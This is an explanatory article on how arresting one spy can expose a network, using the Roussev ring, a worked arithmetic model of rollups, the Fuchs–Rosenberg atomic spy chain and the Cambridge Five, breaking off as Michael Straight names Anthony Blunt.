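# How one arrest exposes an agent network through interrogation, cooperation and link analysis

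## What investigators can learn from one captured agent

The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage*, a glossary, defines an agent as someone whom an intelligence service employs unofficially, often as a source of information. Agents also follow people, carry packages and set fires. Few work entirely alone. Someone gives them tasks and someone collects what they produce, so arresting one agent gives police or a security service a chance to find others. Investigators can question the captive, offer a lighter sentence or another benefit in return for help, and search the phones, papers and accounts that the arrest makes available. One arrest sometimes exposes most of a network, but the investigation can also stall at once if the captive stays silent, knew almost nobody, or names someone who has already left the country.

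A British case shows what an arrest can yield. On 8 February 2023 police carried out co-ordinated raids on a group of Bulgarians who had been following journalists and dissidents around Europe for Russia. Their leader, Orlin Roussev, owned a 33-room former hotel in Great Yarmouth, Norfolk. He told detectives almost nothing useful. In his first interviews he firmly denied spying for Russia, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group of six convicted of spying for Russia jailed*. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard (2025), writes in *R v Roussev and others* that twenty months later Roussev claimed to have worked for an Israeli client and said a non-disclosure agreement barred him from naming the client.

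Police took 3,540 exhibits from the building, 1,650 of them digital. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK* lists 221 mobile phones, 495 SIM cards and 258 hard drives and other storage devices from all the group's addresses. Detectives sifted more than 200,000 messages. The Metropolitan Police's *Group convicted of being part of Russian spying operation* describes how they matched these with journeys, bank statements and surveillance footage until they could say who belonged to the group and what each person did in it.

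A year after the raids, police arrested a sixth man, Tihomir Ivanchev. The Metropolitan Police's *Sixth person charged as part of Met investigation into alleged spying* (2024) attributes the arrest to enquiries that followed the first five arrests, but does not specify them. Investigators could have found messages to Ivanchev from Vanya Gaberova, a former girlfriend who had brought him into the group. She had sent him one target's name and contact details, and later asked whether he still had the equipment for Vienna.

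### A network of six people

A small invented network makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Ben, Ana and Carl photograph railway depots for a foreign intelligence service. They are a cell, a group whose members know one another well but know hardly anyone else involved. Viktor is their handler, the person who gives them tasks and receives the results. He recruited Ben in a café years ago under the name Oleg and has kept away ever since. Marta, a courier, carries memory cards to Viktor and brings cash back. She has also recruited Dana, a clerk at the railway company, and passes Dana's timetables to the cell. Dana and Ben have never heard of each other. Marta is therefore also a cut-out, an intermediary who stands between them so that they need not know each other.

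(The CIA's *Spy glossary* reserves "handler" for a case officer, meaning a member of the service's own staff. Practice is looser. Roussev took his tasks from Jan Marsalek, an Austrian wanted for fraud, who acted as an intermediary for Russian intelligence, and it makes sense to use the word for anyone in that position.)

Keeping Dana and Ben ignorant of each other is an example of compartmentalization, which means limiting what each member knows about the others and about the operation as a whole. It determines in advance how much damage an arrest can do. Dana could lead police only to Marta. Ben could lead them to four people, one of whom he knows only as Oleg. Marta could lead them to all five. If police catch Ben and he helps them find Marta, who then helps them find Dana, the result is a rollup, a series of arrests in which each one helps investigators find the next person.

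Networks don't all compartmentalize fully, because doing so makes them less effective. Sharing information within a criminal group helps it work, partly by building trust, but also leaves it more exposed to the police. The economics paper *How to organize crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) starts from this trade-off and derives both hierarchies and cells as sensible arrangements. Friendships can also connect parts of a network that were meant to be separate. Suppose Ana and Dana sing in the same choir and have each other's phone numbers. Neither knows about the other's secret work, but their acquaintance is such a connection, called a cross-link.

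Roussev's group was partly compartmented. Ivan Stoyanov, who watched a flat from a parked car and took in parcels, had no contact with anyone employed directly by the Russian state. If police had caught only Stoyanov, he could have identified Roussev and Roussev's deputy, Biser Dzhambazov, but probably no one above them. But rules about who may know whom have little effect when members have close personal ties. Dzhambazov lived with one of the other operatives and was having an affair with a second, who had brought in her own former boyfriend.

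### Talk, bargains and belongings

The most obvious way to find others in the network through Ben is to ask him. He may describe Marta as a tall woman of about forty who comes on Thursdays, but even if this is true, the description fits thousands of people.

A bargain changes what Ben has to gain by answering. A cooperator is someone who gives information or testimony in return for a benefit, and a debriefing is the extended questioning that follows such an agreement, often after a plea or conviction. A sentence reduction for pleading guilty is separate from a benefit for cooperating. Hilliard would have given Roussev 13 years after a trial, but reduced the sentence by about 18 percent, to 10 years and 8 months, because he had pleaded guilty. Roussev got the reduction for being the first to plead and for simplifying the trial, not for giving anyone up. In his agreed basis of plea, he still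 did not accept that Marsalek was the man who gave him orders.

Investigators can use records and belongings without Ben's cooperation, and may learn things from them that he doesn't know. Ben can't tell them about Ana's friend in the choir, but an examiner who has Ana's phone can find her in the contacts list. People delete things, though. Hilliard was satisfied that Gaberova had deleted messages or been party to their deletion, and warned that what survived was a poor guide to her part. Spies also carry receipts and ticket stubs, which they call "pocket litter", to make an invented identity look real. Of the 75 passports and identity documents that police took from the Roussev group, 55 were in other people's names, so finding a name in a search does not by itself show that the person belongs to the network.

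Each route is more useful when investigators can check its results against another's. Suppose a detective searching Carl's phone finds a photograph, taken on a Thursday, with a tall woman at the next table. Ben's description was useless for finding Marta among strangers, but it is enough to pick her out of the photograph, which in turn tests whether Ben was telling the truth. Ben will also find questions about the photograph harder to answer than "Who is the courier?", because he can no longer tell how much the police already know. A prosecutor considering a deal with Ben now has a way to check some of his information.

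Something similar happened with the Roussev group's work in Montenegro, where they were watching a Russian whom Moscow wanted back. Ivanchev told police that he had met a Russian woman there who frightened him, but did not say why. Katrin Ivanova, another of the operatives, said in evidence that she had met a Russian couple interested in the same target. Neither statement reveals much by itself, but Dzhambazov had forwarded messages to Ivanova that February about the Russians taking over and about a Russian undercover team. From the statements and messages together, Hilliard was sure that Ivanchev and Ivanova had met a second surveillance team and had known what it was. He did not name the Russian woman in his remarks.

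Commander Dominic Murphy, head of the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism command, attributed Roussev's guilty plea in large part to the analysis of the messages and of the items from his home. By the time Roussev pleaded guilty, detectives already had most of what he could have told them about his co-defendants.

### Four questions and some arithmetic

Whether Ben's arrest leads to another comes down to four questions:

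1. How many others in the network does he know of?
2. How many of them does he disclose, by talking or through what police find on him?
3. How many of those can police identify?
4. How many of the people identified can police still catch?

Ben knows of four. Suppose that he discloses half of them, that police can put a real identity to half of those, and that half of the people they identify are still within reach. Then

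4 known × 0.5 disclosed × 0.5 identified × 0.5 caught = 0.5 further arrests.

An average of half an arrest per captive means that ten captives like Ben would lead to about five more. If those five led to arrests at the same rate, they would add two or three, and those would add about one. The series 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1, so an arrest like Ben's leads on average to one more in total. But more than half of such arrests would lead to no others. If each of Ben's four acquaintances independently has a one-in-eight chance of being arrested, the chance that none of them is arrested is 0.875 to the fourth power, or about 59 percent.

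If each of the three fractions rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the product rises from 0.5 to about 2.05. Two arrests then lead to about four more, and those four to eight or nine, until the rollup runs out of people or something changes. The threshold is an average of one further arrest per captive. Each round of arrests is on average smaller than the last below that threshold, and can be larger above it. Even above it, a rollup may fail at the start if the first captive gives nothing away. The chance of that here is about 6 percent, again assuming independent risks.

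This calculation is an accounting aid, not a measured law. The halves are made up. Carl mostly knows people Ben also knew, so arrests yield fewer new names as they go on. An average also hides Marta, whose arrest matters more than anyone else's in the network. And multiplying averages is only exact if the fractions are unrelated, which they aren't. For example, a captive who holds out for a month and then tells everything may disclose a lot but leave few people still there to catch. *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) combines the last three questions into a single probability that a captive's contact is caught too, after which the extent of the arrests depends on the shape of the network.

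How many names a captured agent knows is partly up to the network's organisers. In *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac assume that organisers adjust a network's structure to what the law allows interrogators to do. If they are right, organisers may respond to a state that gets better at extracting names by letting each agent know fewer of them.

The first person caught is often badly placed to expose the rest of the network. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015), a mathematical model of criminal recruitment and arrest, assumes that the members closest to visible street activity are the easiest to detect. It notes that chains of investigation in drug cases have sometimes reached senior traffickers and sometimes ended in public embarrassment. Intelligence services can also deliberately influence who gets caught. The Spy Museum's glossary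 defines a "discard" as an agent whom a service allows the enemy to catch to protect more valuable ones.

A captured agent's acquaintances may also be no help in finding the handlers. In December 2026 Israeli police and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, announced that they had arrested six Israelis, including a soldier, on suspicion of contact with Iranian intelligence operatives. They said that five of the six had carried out tasks for payment in cryptocurrency, including photographing places in Eilat, Ashdod and Netanya. According to Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026), some of the suspects communicated with the operatives through a Telegram group called "The Agents". Investigators found that relatives and other citizens had known about the contact, and questioned some of them. Such people can be useful witnesses, but they do not bring investigators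 closer to the handlers in Iran.

Speed matters less when suspects stay where they are or are already out of reach. Ivanchev, who had left the group before the raids, was living in west London when police arrested him a year later. Marsalek had fled Germany to avoid arrest on fraud charges, and moving faster in Great Yarmouth would not have put him within reach.

### Leads, identifications and evidence

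A description such as "tall, about forty, comes on Thursdays" is a lead, which helps investigators decide where to look. They have an identification when they can say that the woman in Carl's photograph is Marta and give her surname and address. To convict her, they need evidence that a court will admit and that proves what the offence requires, which may well include what Marta knew about the packages she was carrying.

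Prosecuting a spy can be harder than finding one, and many have gone free, according to Poteat (2017), writing in the journal of an association of former American intelligence officers. Part of the reason is legal. *Admissibility of (Counter) Intelligence Information as Evidence*, published by DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security services, reports that courts in most European Union countries treat what an intelligence service has gathered as general information. It can prompt an independent police investigation, which then has to find its own proof. British practice leaves more room for using intelligence in court. MI5, the domestic security service, says it plans its investigations with the law of evidence in mind so that the results can potentially go before a court, and it has to take into account the Crown's duty to disclose material to the defence.

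Spying also often leaves little direct proof. In a study of evidence in espionage prosecutions, Rosamund Thomas calls a reliable confession a key source of admissible evidence, since the other evidence may be only circumstantial, with no spy equipment and no proven meeting with a foreign agent. Investigators therefore have two reasons to want a captive to talk. A name given in an interview can greatly help them find other agents, even if no jury ever hears it. A confession can also convict the person who makes it without leading to anyone else.

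In the case against Roussev's group, prosecutors had plenty of equipment as evidence, but they also had to show that each person charged with conspiracy had joined an agreement to gather information, intending it to be useful to Russia. A photograph Gaberova took at Munich airport of a wanted poster for Marsalek helped here too. Hilliard was sure that she took it because she knew of his involvement.

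The convictions did not depend on proving that Marsalek was the Russian agent in the conspiracy. The February 2024 charge against Ivanchev named Marsalek as a fellow conspirator, but the conspiracy count that Roussev admitted that November referred only to a Russian agent using the alias "Rupert Ticz". Prosecutors said that Ticz was Marsalek. Roussev did not accept this but agreed that the agent's identity made no difference.

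An account of any such case can end with the same tally, as far as the records allow: whom the captives knew, whom they named, whom police caught, who fled and who was never found. In the Roussev case police caught six people. The first five arrests appear to have come from the investigation that led to the raids, not from anything a captive said. That leaves one further arrest, Ivanchev's, from five captives, or 0.2 per captive. Hilliard's remarks do not show Roussev naming anybody. Marsalek was identified but out of reach. The Russians in Montenegro and a Russian agent in Istanbul to whom Dzhambazov had passed a laptop are unnamed in the remarks, and the conspiracy charge ends its list of participants with "others unknown".

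## From Klaus Fuchs to the Rosenbergs, 1950–1951

On 24 January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working on atomic energy for the British government, confessed to William Skardon of MI5 that he had spied for the Soviet Union. During the war Fuchs had been on the British team at the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Seven months after his confession, the FBI had five more people in custody. Fuchs had helped it find a courier, the courier had helped it find a soldier, and the soldier had named his brother-in-law, the New York engineer Julius Rosenberg. Rosenberg admitted nothing and named nobody, and the arrests soon ended.

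Decrypted Soviet cables, not a captive, led investigators to Fuchs. American codebreakers could read some of the wartime cables between Moscow and the New York station of the KGB (as historians usually call the Soviet service, whatever its name at the time) because the Soviets had reused encryption keys meant to be used once. KGB officers used the code name REST for Fuchs but reported a good deal about him. The National Security Agency's history of the project, *Venona*, reprints a June 1944 cable that names a report he had handed over, and another from that August about sending a courier to his sister after he had stopped turning up to meetings. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*, the historian points out that few senior scientists had worked first at Columbia University and then at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. The FBI and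 British intelligence had settled on Fuchs by August 1949, according to a secret memorandum by the codebreakers' employer, the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950).

The cables were too secret to produce in court, so MI5 needed Fuchs to admit what he had done. He denied it at first. Haynes attributes his eventual confession to hard questioning over a couple of meetings. Even then, Fuchs was less frank about his later spying in England than about the Manhattan Project, perhaps because he thought the spying in England would add more to his sentence. British authorities arrested him on 2 February.

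### Finding "Raymond"

Fuchs had met the same courier in New York, Boston and New Mexico but knew him only as Raymond (Ehrman 2002, reviewing Sam Roberts's *The Brother*). He could describe the man's appearance, give fairly accurate dates for their meetings and say that Raymond had some training in chemistry. Robert Lamphere, who supervised the FBI's search, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the description seemed to fit about two million American men, and that New York alone had at least fifty thousand chemists.

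Distillations' *Harry Gold* (2019), a magazine profile of the courier, counts 1,500 suspects in the search for him, with 12 agents working on the case full time and 60 part time. The FBI requested information on 75,000 permits for combustible materials and sent agents to New Mexico's bus stations to ask whether anyone remembered a heavy-set man carrying an envelope five years earlier.

The FBI already had Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, in its files. In 1947 Gold's employer Abe Brothman, a chemist who had also spied for the Soviets, had implicated him. Both men then lied to a grand jury, and the FBI could not disprove their stories. In 1950 agents illegally broke into Brothman's laboratory and found papers by Gold on thermal diffusion. This excited them because Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion. The two processes are different, but the mistaken connection led the agents back to Gold's file.

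AFSA's memorandum gives the codebreakers more of the credit, attributing the identification to details in the 1944 cables together with what Fuchs and his sister, Kristel Heineman, said under questioning. The two accounts are compatible, since the FBI could have used the cables to test a suspect it had found by other means. Gold had also made himself easier to find by working for Brothman, even though his handlers had warned him that the FBI was watching Brothman. When Gold told his handler about the job in December 1946, the handler became upset and walked out of the meeting.

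Two agents visited Gold at his laboratory in Philadelphia on 15 May 1950. He denied ever having been west of the Mississippi and said he recognized Fuchs only from magazines. The agents had no warrant, but he agreed to let them search his bedroom the following Monday, when his father and brother would be out. He spent much of the weekend in the laboratory finishing experiments and began destroying papers at five on Monday morning. Later that morning an agent took down *Principles of Chemical Engineering*, and a street map of Santa Fe fell out. Gold had picked it up at a museum while waiting for Fuchs. He asked for a minute to think and then confessed.

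According to Distillations, Gold could probably have walked free even then, because the FBI had no hard evidence and Fuchs seemed unlikely to inform on him. But on that same day, 22 May, Lamphere was in London showing photographs of Gold to Fuchs, who identified him as Raymond. Fuchs could recognise Gold, although his description, like Ben's of Marta, had been of little use for finding him. It is unclear whether an American jury would have convicted Gold on the word of a prisoner in Britain, but Gold's confession meant that this was never tested.

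At first Gold intended to take his punishment without naming anyone else. Then his brother asked him how he could have been such a jerk, and his father, in tears, asked whether this would affect his job at the hospital. Gold later said these visits knocked down the mental barrier he had built against informing. He pleaded guilty without asking for a deal, wrote a 123-page account of his spying and answered questions for so long that one agent compared it to squeezing a lemon. The FBI opened 49 espionage cases based on his information.

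Although he had asked for nothing, he was not completely candid. For weeks he gave agents a false account of his last meetings with a Russian in the autumn of 1949, apparently because he worried that they would count against him as a new crime. He corrected the account in stages from late July.

### The soldier in Albuquerque

From the beginning of June, Gold described a soldier he had met in Albuquerque in June 1945 and had paid $500 for sketches and notes on the bomb. He could not recall the soldier's name, but he thought the wife might have been called Ruth, and he could describe the street where they lived.

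The codebreakers could supply some of what Gold had forgotten, but probably not the meeting itself. They had translated nearly half of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow for 1944, but only 51 of 1,199 for 1945. The 1944 cables mention a source at Los Alamos called KALIBR, whose wife had visited him that November. The FBI also found that David Greenglass, a former army machinist, had taken a furlough that fitted Gold's dates. His wife, Ruth, had rented the Albuquerque apartment. On 15 June Gold picked out Greenglass's photograph and wrote on the back: "This is the man I contacted in Albuquerque, New Mexico in June 1945."

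Agents questioned Greenglass in New York a few hours later, and he confessed after hearing that Gold had. He said Ruth had brought him an invitation to spy from Julius Rosenberg, his sister Ethel's husband. Greenglass could have identified Rosenberg even if Rosenberg had used a false name. They had known each other since Greenglass was about twelve, when Rosenberg was courting Ethel, and Greenglass had later worked in Rosenberg's machine shop.

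Greenglass also had far more to lose by staying silent than Gold did. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, and Greenglass had just admitted spying at the laboratory that designed the American one. Haynes thinks Greenglass was wondering whether he faced execution or only a very long sentence, and whether Ruth would go to prison too, leaving their children without either parent.

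Once the FBI had Rosenberg's name, it could make sense of cables that had puzzled it. An agent called first ANTENNA and then LIBERAL appears in 23 decrypted messages, recruiting engineers and arranging for documents to be photographed. According to one message, LIBERAL's wife was named Ethel, was 29 and had been married for five years. The FBI could also check Greenglass's account against the cables, which mattered because he was frightened and accusing a relative.

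The FBI questioned Julius Rosenberg on 16 June but did not arrest him. It kept him under surveillance for a month while Greenglass negotiated and supplied more detail, then arrested him on 17 July and Ethel on 11 August. The delay may have strengthened the case against Julius, but it also gave his friends time to leave. They had already had months of warning. Greenglass told the FBI that after Fuchs's arrest Rosenberg had predicted the trail would lead to Gold.

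### One courier for two spies

Gold should never have met Greenglass. Both Fuchs and Greenglass spied at Los Alamos, but Fuchs came to the KGB from Soviet military intelligence in Britain, and Greenglass came through his family in New York. If each had kept his own courier, Fuchs's confession could have led to Gold without leading to the Rosenbergs.

In the spring of 1945 Gold met his handler, Anatoli Yatskov, in a New York bar to plan a trip to see Fuchs. Yatskov was a KGB officer who worked at the Soviet consulate under the name Yakovlev. He then told Gold to make a second visit while in New Mexico. Gold knew this was dangerous and later said he had "almost flatly refused". Yatskov shouted at him until he gave in, then handed him a name, an address and half of a cut-up Jell-O box.

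Gold met Fuchs in Santa Fe on Saturday 2 June and took a packet of papers from him. He reached Albuquerque that evening, found nobody home and spent the night on a cot in a boarding-house hallway with Fuchs's papers still in his possession. Next morning Greenglass answered the door in army trousers. Gold later testified that he introduced himself with the words "I come from Julius". If he remembered correctly, he was using the recruiter's real first name, which a courier had no need to know. Greenglass produced the matching half of the box, but he hadn't written anything down yet, so Gold had to come back in the afternoon.

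The KGB's New York station had seen the danger six months earlier. In a cable to Moscow of 13 December 1944, an officer whose signature the codebreakers could not recover called it "risky to concentrate all the contacts relating to ENORMOZ on ARNO alone". ENORMOZ was the atomic bomb project and ARNO was Gold. The officer also saw an advantage in using one courier, which limited the number of people who knew. For the time being the station left the Greenglasses in contact with Rosenberg. Baccara and Bar-Isaac describe this trade-off, but here the KGB was short of couriers, and Haynes thinks it had nobody else to send.

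(Moscow did criticize Yatskov a month after the Albuquerque trip, for "completely unsatisfactory work" with the atomic agents. But the complaint concerned another incident, involving a colleague of the physicist Theodore Hall.)

Haynes calls the errand one of the KGB's terrible mistakes. Without it, he says, there would have been no Rosenberg case and nobody would have exposed Rosenberg's network. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because the cables named several of Rosenberg's contacts. One from May 1944 is a request for Moscow's approval to recruit Alfred Sarant. Another from that July describes Rosenberg's visit to his school friend Max Elitcher and gives details of Elitcher's job and education. With patience, the FBI might have identified LIBERAL by looking for a friend the two men had in common. But it would still have needed Greenglass as a witness to put before a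 jury.

Hall's case shows how a separate courier could protect an agent. Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered his services to the KGB in the autumn of 1944. The New York station proposed to keep in touch with him only through his friend Saville Sax. When Gold began to talk in 1950, he could not name Hall because he did not know about him.

### Where the arrests stopped

In December 1944 the New York station reported that LIBERAL, its codename for Julius Rosenberg, was handling eight people, and worried that he was overworked. Of everyone arrested, he was therefore best placed to identify more agents. He and his wife Ethel denied everything. According to Ronald Radosh and Joyce Milton, whose 1983 book Ehrman discusses, the FBI tried to use Ethel to extract a confession from Julius. Neither this nor the death sentences that followed the couple's trial in March 1951 produced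 one. The government executed them on 19 June 1953.

Julius let slip to a fellow inmate that the Rosenbergs had sat for passport photographs. The inmate, who had befriended him and begun informing for the FBI, reported this. Agents found the photographer, who testified at the end of the trial that the sitting took place in mid-June 1950. The evidence made the couple appear ready to flee and helped convict them, but it led to no new suspects.

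Cables described Julius Rosenberg paying Communist Party dues to someone called CHESTER, whom the codebreakers in August 1950 took for an atomic scientist. They had a possible name, but AFSA complained that Rosenberg's refusal to talk left no satisfactory basis for arresting or interrogating the man. The later NSA history identifies CHESTER as Bernard Schuster, a Communist Party official who ran background checks for the KGB. An answer from Rosenberg might have exposed Schuster, and it might also have cleared a scientist who had come under suspicion by mistake.

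The FBI identified two other members of the group but was too late to catch them. Greenglass had heard Julius say that Joel Barr, an engineer and former classmate, was also spying. The FBI traced Barr to Paris, but he had disappeared by the time agents reached his apartment. Sarant, Barr's best friend, crossed into Mexico on 9 August 1950 and also vanished.

Morton Sobell, a radar engineer and another of Rosenberg's classmates, also nearly got away. He stopped going to work after 16 June, the day the FBI first questioned Rosenberg. According to the FBI's account, *The Atom Spy Case*, he flew to Mexico City with his family on 22 June. He sent letters home through a man whose handwriting the FBI's laboratory recognized on the envelopes. Mexican police seized him in August while he was looking for a passage to Europe and took him to the border at Laredo, Texas, where FBI agents arrested him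 on the 18th.

AFSA credits Gold with identifying Sobell, while the FBI credits Elitcher, a classmate of Sobell and Julius Rosenberg who had once shared lodgings with Sobell. Elitcher is the likelier source. As the first trial witness, he described Sobell delivering a roll of film to Rosenberg in 1948, while Gold's evidence concerned atomic espionage. If this is right, the arrest came from questioning a suspect's friends rather than from anything a prisoner said. Sobell did not testify, and the judge sentenced him to thirty years. He did not admit until 2008 that he and Julius had passed military and industrial information to the Soviets.

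William Perl, who worked on aircraft research for the government, was by some measures a more valuable source than Greenglass. The New York station asked Moscow to pay him $500 because his material was at least as valuable as that of others who had received a bonus. It also moved a couple to Cleveland, apparently to collect his material. The government could not present any of this to a jury, and it convicted him only of perjury, which did not require proof that he had spied.

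Hall could not be charged even with perjury. The codebreakers had his name in plain text in a cable of 12 November 1944, which reported that he had handed over an account of Los Alamos and a list of its key people. In August 1950 the FBI knew that he and Sax were both at the University of Chicago. AFSA wrote that the FBI could not arrest them yet because nothing outside the cables pointed to their activities. The FBI questioned both men in 1951, but neither was charged. Agents had no comparable evidence against Hall that they could reveal, whereas Gold had confessed when they found a map in his bedroom, and Greenglass when they told him that Gold had talked.

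AFSA's memorandum opens with the claim that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring. But Yatskov later said that the FBI had uncovered less than half of his network, according to the *Rosenberg Atomic Espionage Spy Case Chronology*. He said this to Dobbs (1992), who interviewed him for *How Soviets Stole U.S. Atom Secrets*, published on the front page of the *Washington Post* on 4 October 1992. The chronology dates the interview to October 1995, but Yatskov had died in March 1993.

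The claim of "less than half" is a retired spymaster's boast. It is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it, and it is hard to test without knowing whom he counted. He also said that he had never known the Rosenbergs, whereas the NSA history calls him Julius's handler, so at least one account is mistaken. Still, AFSA was certainly too optimistic. Its list of arrests leaves out Russell McNutt, an engineer Rosenberg had recruited, who helped design the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Most of the cover names in the decrypted cables remain unidentified. In 2019 historians identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, an army technician named Oscar Seborer.

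### What the government got from David Greenglass

The case against Ethel Rosenberg depended much more on the bargain struck by her brother, David Greenglass, than the case against Julius did. Greenglass pleaded guilty and received fifteen years, of which he served less than ten. He seems to have cared most about what happened to his wife, Ruth, whom prosecutors never indicted. He had his lawyers warn the FBI that if it touched a hair on her head, he would kill himself and it would have no case.

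David Greenglass's account of his sister changed before the trial. In August 1950, the month of Ethel's arrest, he told a grand jury that he had passed information to Julius on a street corner and that Ethel had not been involved. "I never spoke to my sister about this at all," he testified. In February 1951, ten days before the trial, he said that he had handed over information in the Rosenbergs' living room with Ethel present and that she had typed his notes. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Rosenberg Trial* (2018), his wife, Ruth, had recalled the typing first, and the government told him that he would be making a liar of her if he did not support her account. The government also kept up the threat of indicting Ruth so that he would not change his mind. The defence never saw his grand jury testimony.

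In December 2001, David Greenglass said on CBS television that his testimony about the typing might not have been true and that he could no longer remember whether Ethel had done it. He also said that a prosecutor had influenced him to incriminate his sister to save his wife, Ruth. On another occasion he said he thought Ruth had probably done the typing. In 2008 a judge ordered the release of testimony by 43 of the 46 grand jury witnesses, including Ruth, and this testimony contradicted what the Greenglasses had told the trial jury. David's transcript stayed sealed then because he was alive and objected.

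His retraction does not settle whether Ethel knew about the spying or helped with it, because there is other evidence. The most important is a cable of 27 November 1944, which says that LIBERAL's wife knew about her husband's work and the role of two of his agents, and that "in view of delicate health" she "does not work". The last phrase could mean either that she did no work for the KGB or that she had no job outside the home, which was true of Ethel. Meredith Gardner, the codebreaker who first analysed the message, noted both readings in 1948. The AFSA memorandum of 22 August 1950, written eleven days after Ethel's arrest, gives only the first, stating that she knew about her husband's work but that because of ill health "she did not engage in the work herself".

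Ethel Rosenberg's defenders can fairly point out that the government's own codebreakers were describing her in this way while prosecutors built a case against her. But the memorandum only interprets the cable, so it adds no separate evidence. It also omits a cable of 21 September 1944 in which LIBERAL "and his wife" recommend Ruth Greenglass to the KGB as an intelligent and clever girl. That recommendation, though only a sentence long, counts as help with recruitment. David's statement that he never spoke to his sister about spying does not rebut this, because the approach went through Ruth.

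Historians disagree about how involved Ethel Rosenberg was in the spying. Five concluded in 2014 that Soviet documents show she took an active part and attended meetings with Julius and his sources, though they found no evidence that she typed particular notes. Walter Schneir thought that the Greenglasses had fabricated the evidence against her. Sobell, after admitting his own part, said that she was guilty only of being Julius's wife. Radosh and Milton held that she knew of the spying and supported it but was not involved deeply enough to justify a capital charge.

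On this evidence, Ethel very likely knew about the espionage and likely helped recruit Ruth. The claim that she typed the notes rests on two witnesses who were protecting themselves and each other, and one of them later retracted it. The NSA history acknowledges that the best evidence against Ethel came from the courtroom, not the cables. Ruth's role is far better documented. She had a cover name, OSA, while Ethel had none, and a cable reports that Ruth had agreed to help recruit her husband. The bargain let Ruth stay at home with her children, and her testimony contributed to Ethel's conviction and execution.

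Greenglass's information still had value. Radosh and Milton judged that he had mostly told the FBI the truth, and the cables support what he said about Julius. He named Julius on the day agents first questioned him, before he had a deal and when the FBI could check the claim. He said that Ethel had typed the notes eight months later, as part of a deal, when prosecutors had a trial date and a weak case against her.

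### The count

Six people were imprisoned or executed for spying: Fuchs, Gold, David Greenglass, the two Rosenbergs and Sobell. Fuchs led to Gold, Gold to Greenglass, and Greenglass to both Rosenbergs. The Rosenbergs and Sobell led to nobody. The six captives therefore yielded five further arrests, an average of about 0.8 each, although any chain that starts with one person and then stops must average less than one. Courts also convicted Perl of perjury, and Brothman and his business partner, Miriam Moskowitz, of deceiving the grand jury.

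Barr and Sarant fled, and Yatskov had left the United States in December 1946. The government knew about Ruth Greenglass, Hall and Sax but charged none of them. AFSA's list of arrests does not include McNutt, and the NSA history still describes NIL, one of the two agents whose role Ethel knew about, as unidentified.

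## How the Cambridge spies were exposed through late confessions and immunity

William Skardon, the MI5 officer to whom Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950, questioned Anthony Blunt, another suspected Soviet agent, in 1952. Blunt was an art historian who had worked for MI5 during the war and now looked after the royal family's pictures. He was evasive and did not confess until 1964, when MI5 promised not to prosecute him.

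Blunt belonged to the group now known as the Cambridge Five. The others were the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, Kim Philby of the foreign intelligence service MI6, and the civil servant John Cairncross. All five had studied at Cambridge, and Soviet intelligence recruited them in the 1930s. MI5 suspected all five by the end of 1952, but police never arrested any of them. In January 2025 the National Archives opened MI5's files on Blunt, Philby and Cairncross, which include transcripts and reports of their interviews.

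### Burgess and Maclean disappear

In May 1951 an investigation that had lasted several years led to Maclean. According to *Mr Anthony Blunt*, Prime Minister Thatcher's statement to the House of Commons in November 1979, Philby told Burgess to warn Maclean that he was about to be interrogated, and Burgess used Blunt to contact a Soviet handler who could help with the journey to Russia. Maclean and Burgess left on 25 May, although Blunt later said that Philby had told Burgess not to go.

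Burgess, who was by then in Moscow, probably knew more about the others than anyone else in the group. He had introduced Blunt to his first handler and had briefly been Cairncross's handler himself. His position in the group was like Marta's in the invented network.

He left a flat full of papers. According to coldspur's *To Be Perfectly Blunt* (2025), an independent researcher's study of the released files, an MI5 officer searched the flat with Blunt, who therefore had a chance to remove anything that pointed to him. The papers still included a report in Cairncross's handwriting. Cairncross denied knowingly writing it for the Russians and resigned from the civil service in 1952.

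MI5 also had a lead to Blunt within a fortnight of the escape. Goronwy Rees, a friend of Burgess, reported that Burgess had told him in 1937 that he worked secretly for the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties, and had named Blunt as a source. But Rees could only repeat a fourteen-year-old remark, and MI5 could not question Burgess about it because he had gone to Russia. Blunt denied the allegation, and MI5 found nothing to support it.

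Philby came under suspicion too, and his superiors called him home from Washington. On 12 December 1951 Helenus Milmo, a barrister and MI5 officer, questioned him in an interview whose transcript runs to 89 pages. Dunton points out in *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* that Philby often had no answer to Milmo's questions. He still did not confess, and his failure to answer was not evidence that he had spied.

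### Philby in Beirut

Proof against Philby emerged in 1962. In January 1963 MI6 sent his old friend Nicholas Elliott to confront him in Beirut. On the 11th Philby arrived "sober and cheerful" with a typed statement and apologised for not having finished it. He promised to hand over the rest at dinner that evening, when the two men would go to the Gents together.

The statement covered only 1932 to 1940. In conversation, Philby claimed to have spied from 1934 to 1946 but did not meaningfully explain why he had stopped. He described how he had helped recruit Burgess and Maclean and later tipped them off, according to The Star's *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025). Both had been out of reach for more than eleven years, so naming them did no harm.

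Philby seems to have lied about Blunt, who was still in London. Coldspur found a note in Blunt's file, dated the same day, indicating that Philby did not believe Blunt had worked for the Russians. Philby must have known otherwise, because Blunt later admitted helping him contact Russian intelligence at some point between 1951 and 1956.

Philby told Elliott that he faced a choice "between suicide and prosecution", according to CBS News' *Declassified files reveal new details about notorious British spies*. He then fled to Moscow.

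### Straight, Cairncross and Blunt

Michael Straight, an American magazine publisher who had studied at Cambridge in the mid-1930s, volunteered the information that finally led Blunt to end his denials. In June 1963, facing a likely background check for a possible federal arts appointment, Straight told the FBI that Blunt had recruited him for Soviet intelligence.

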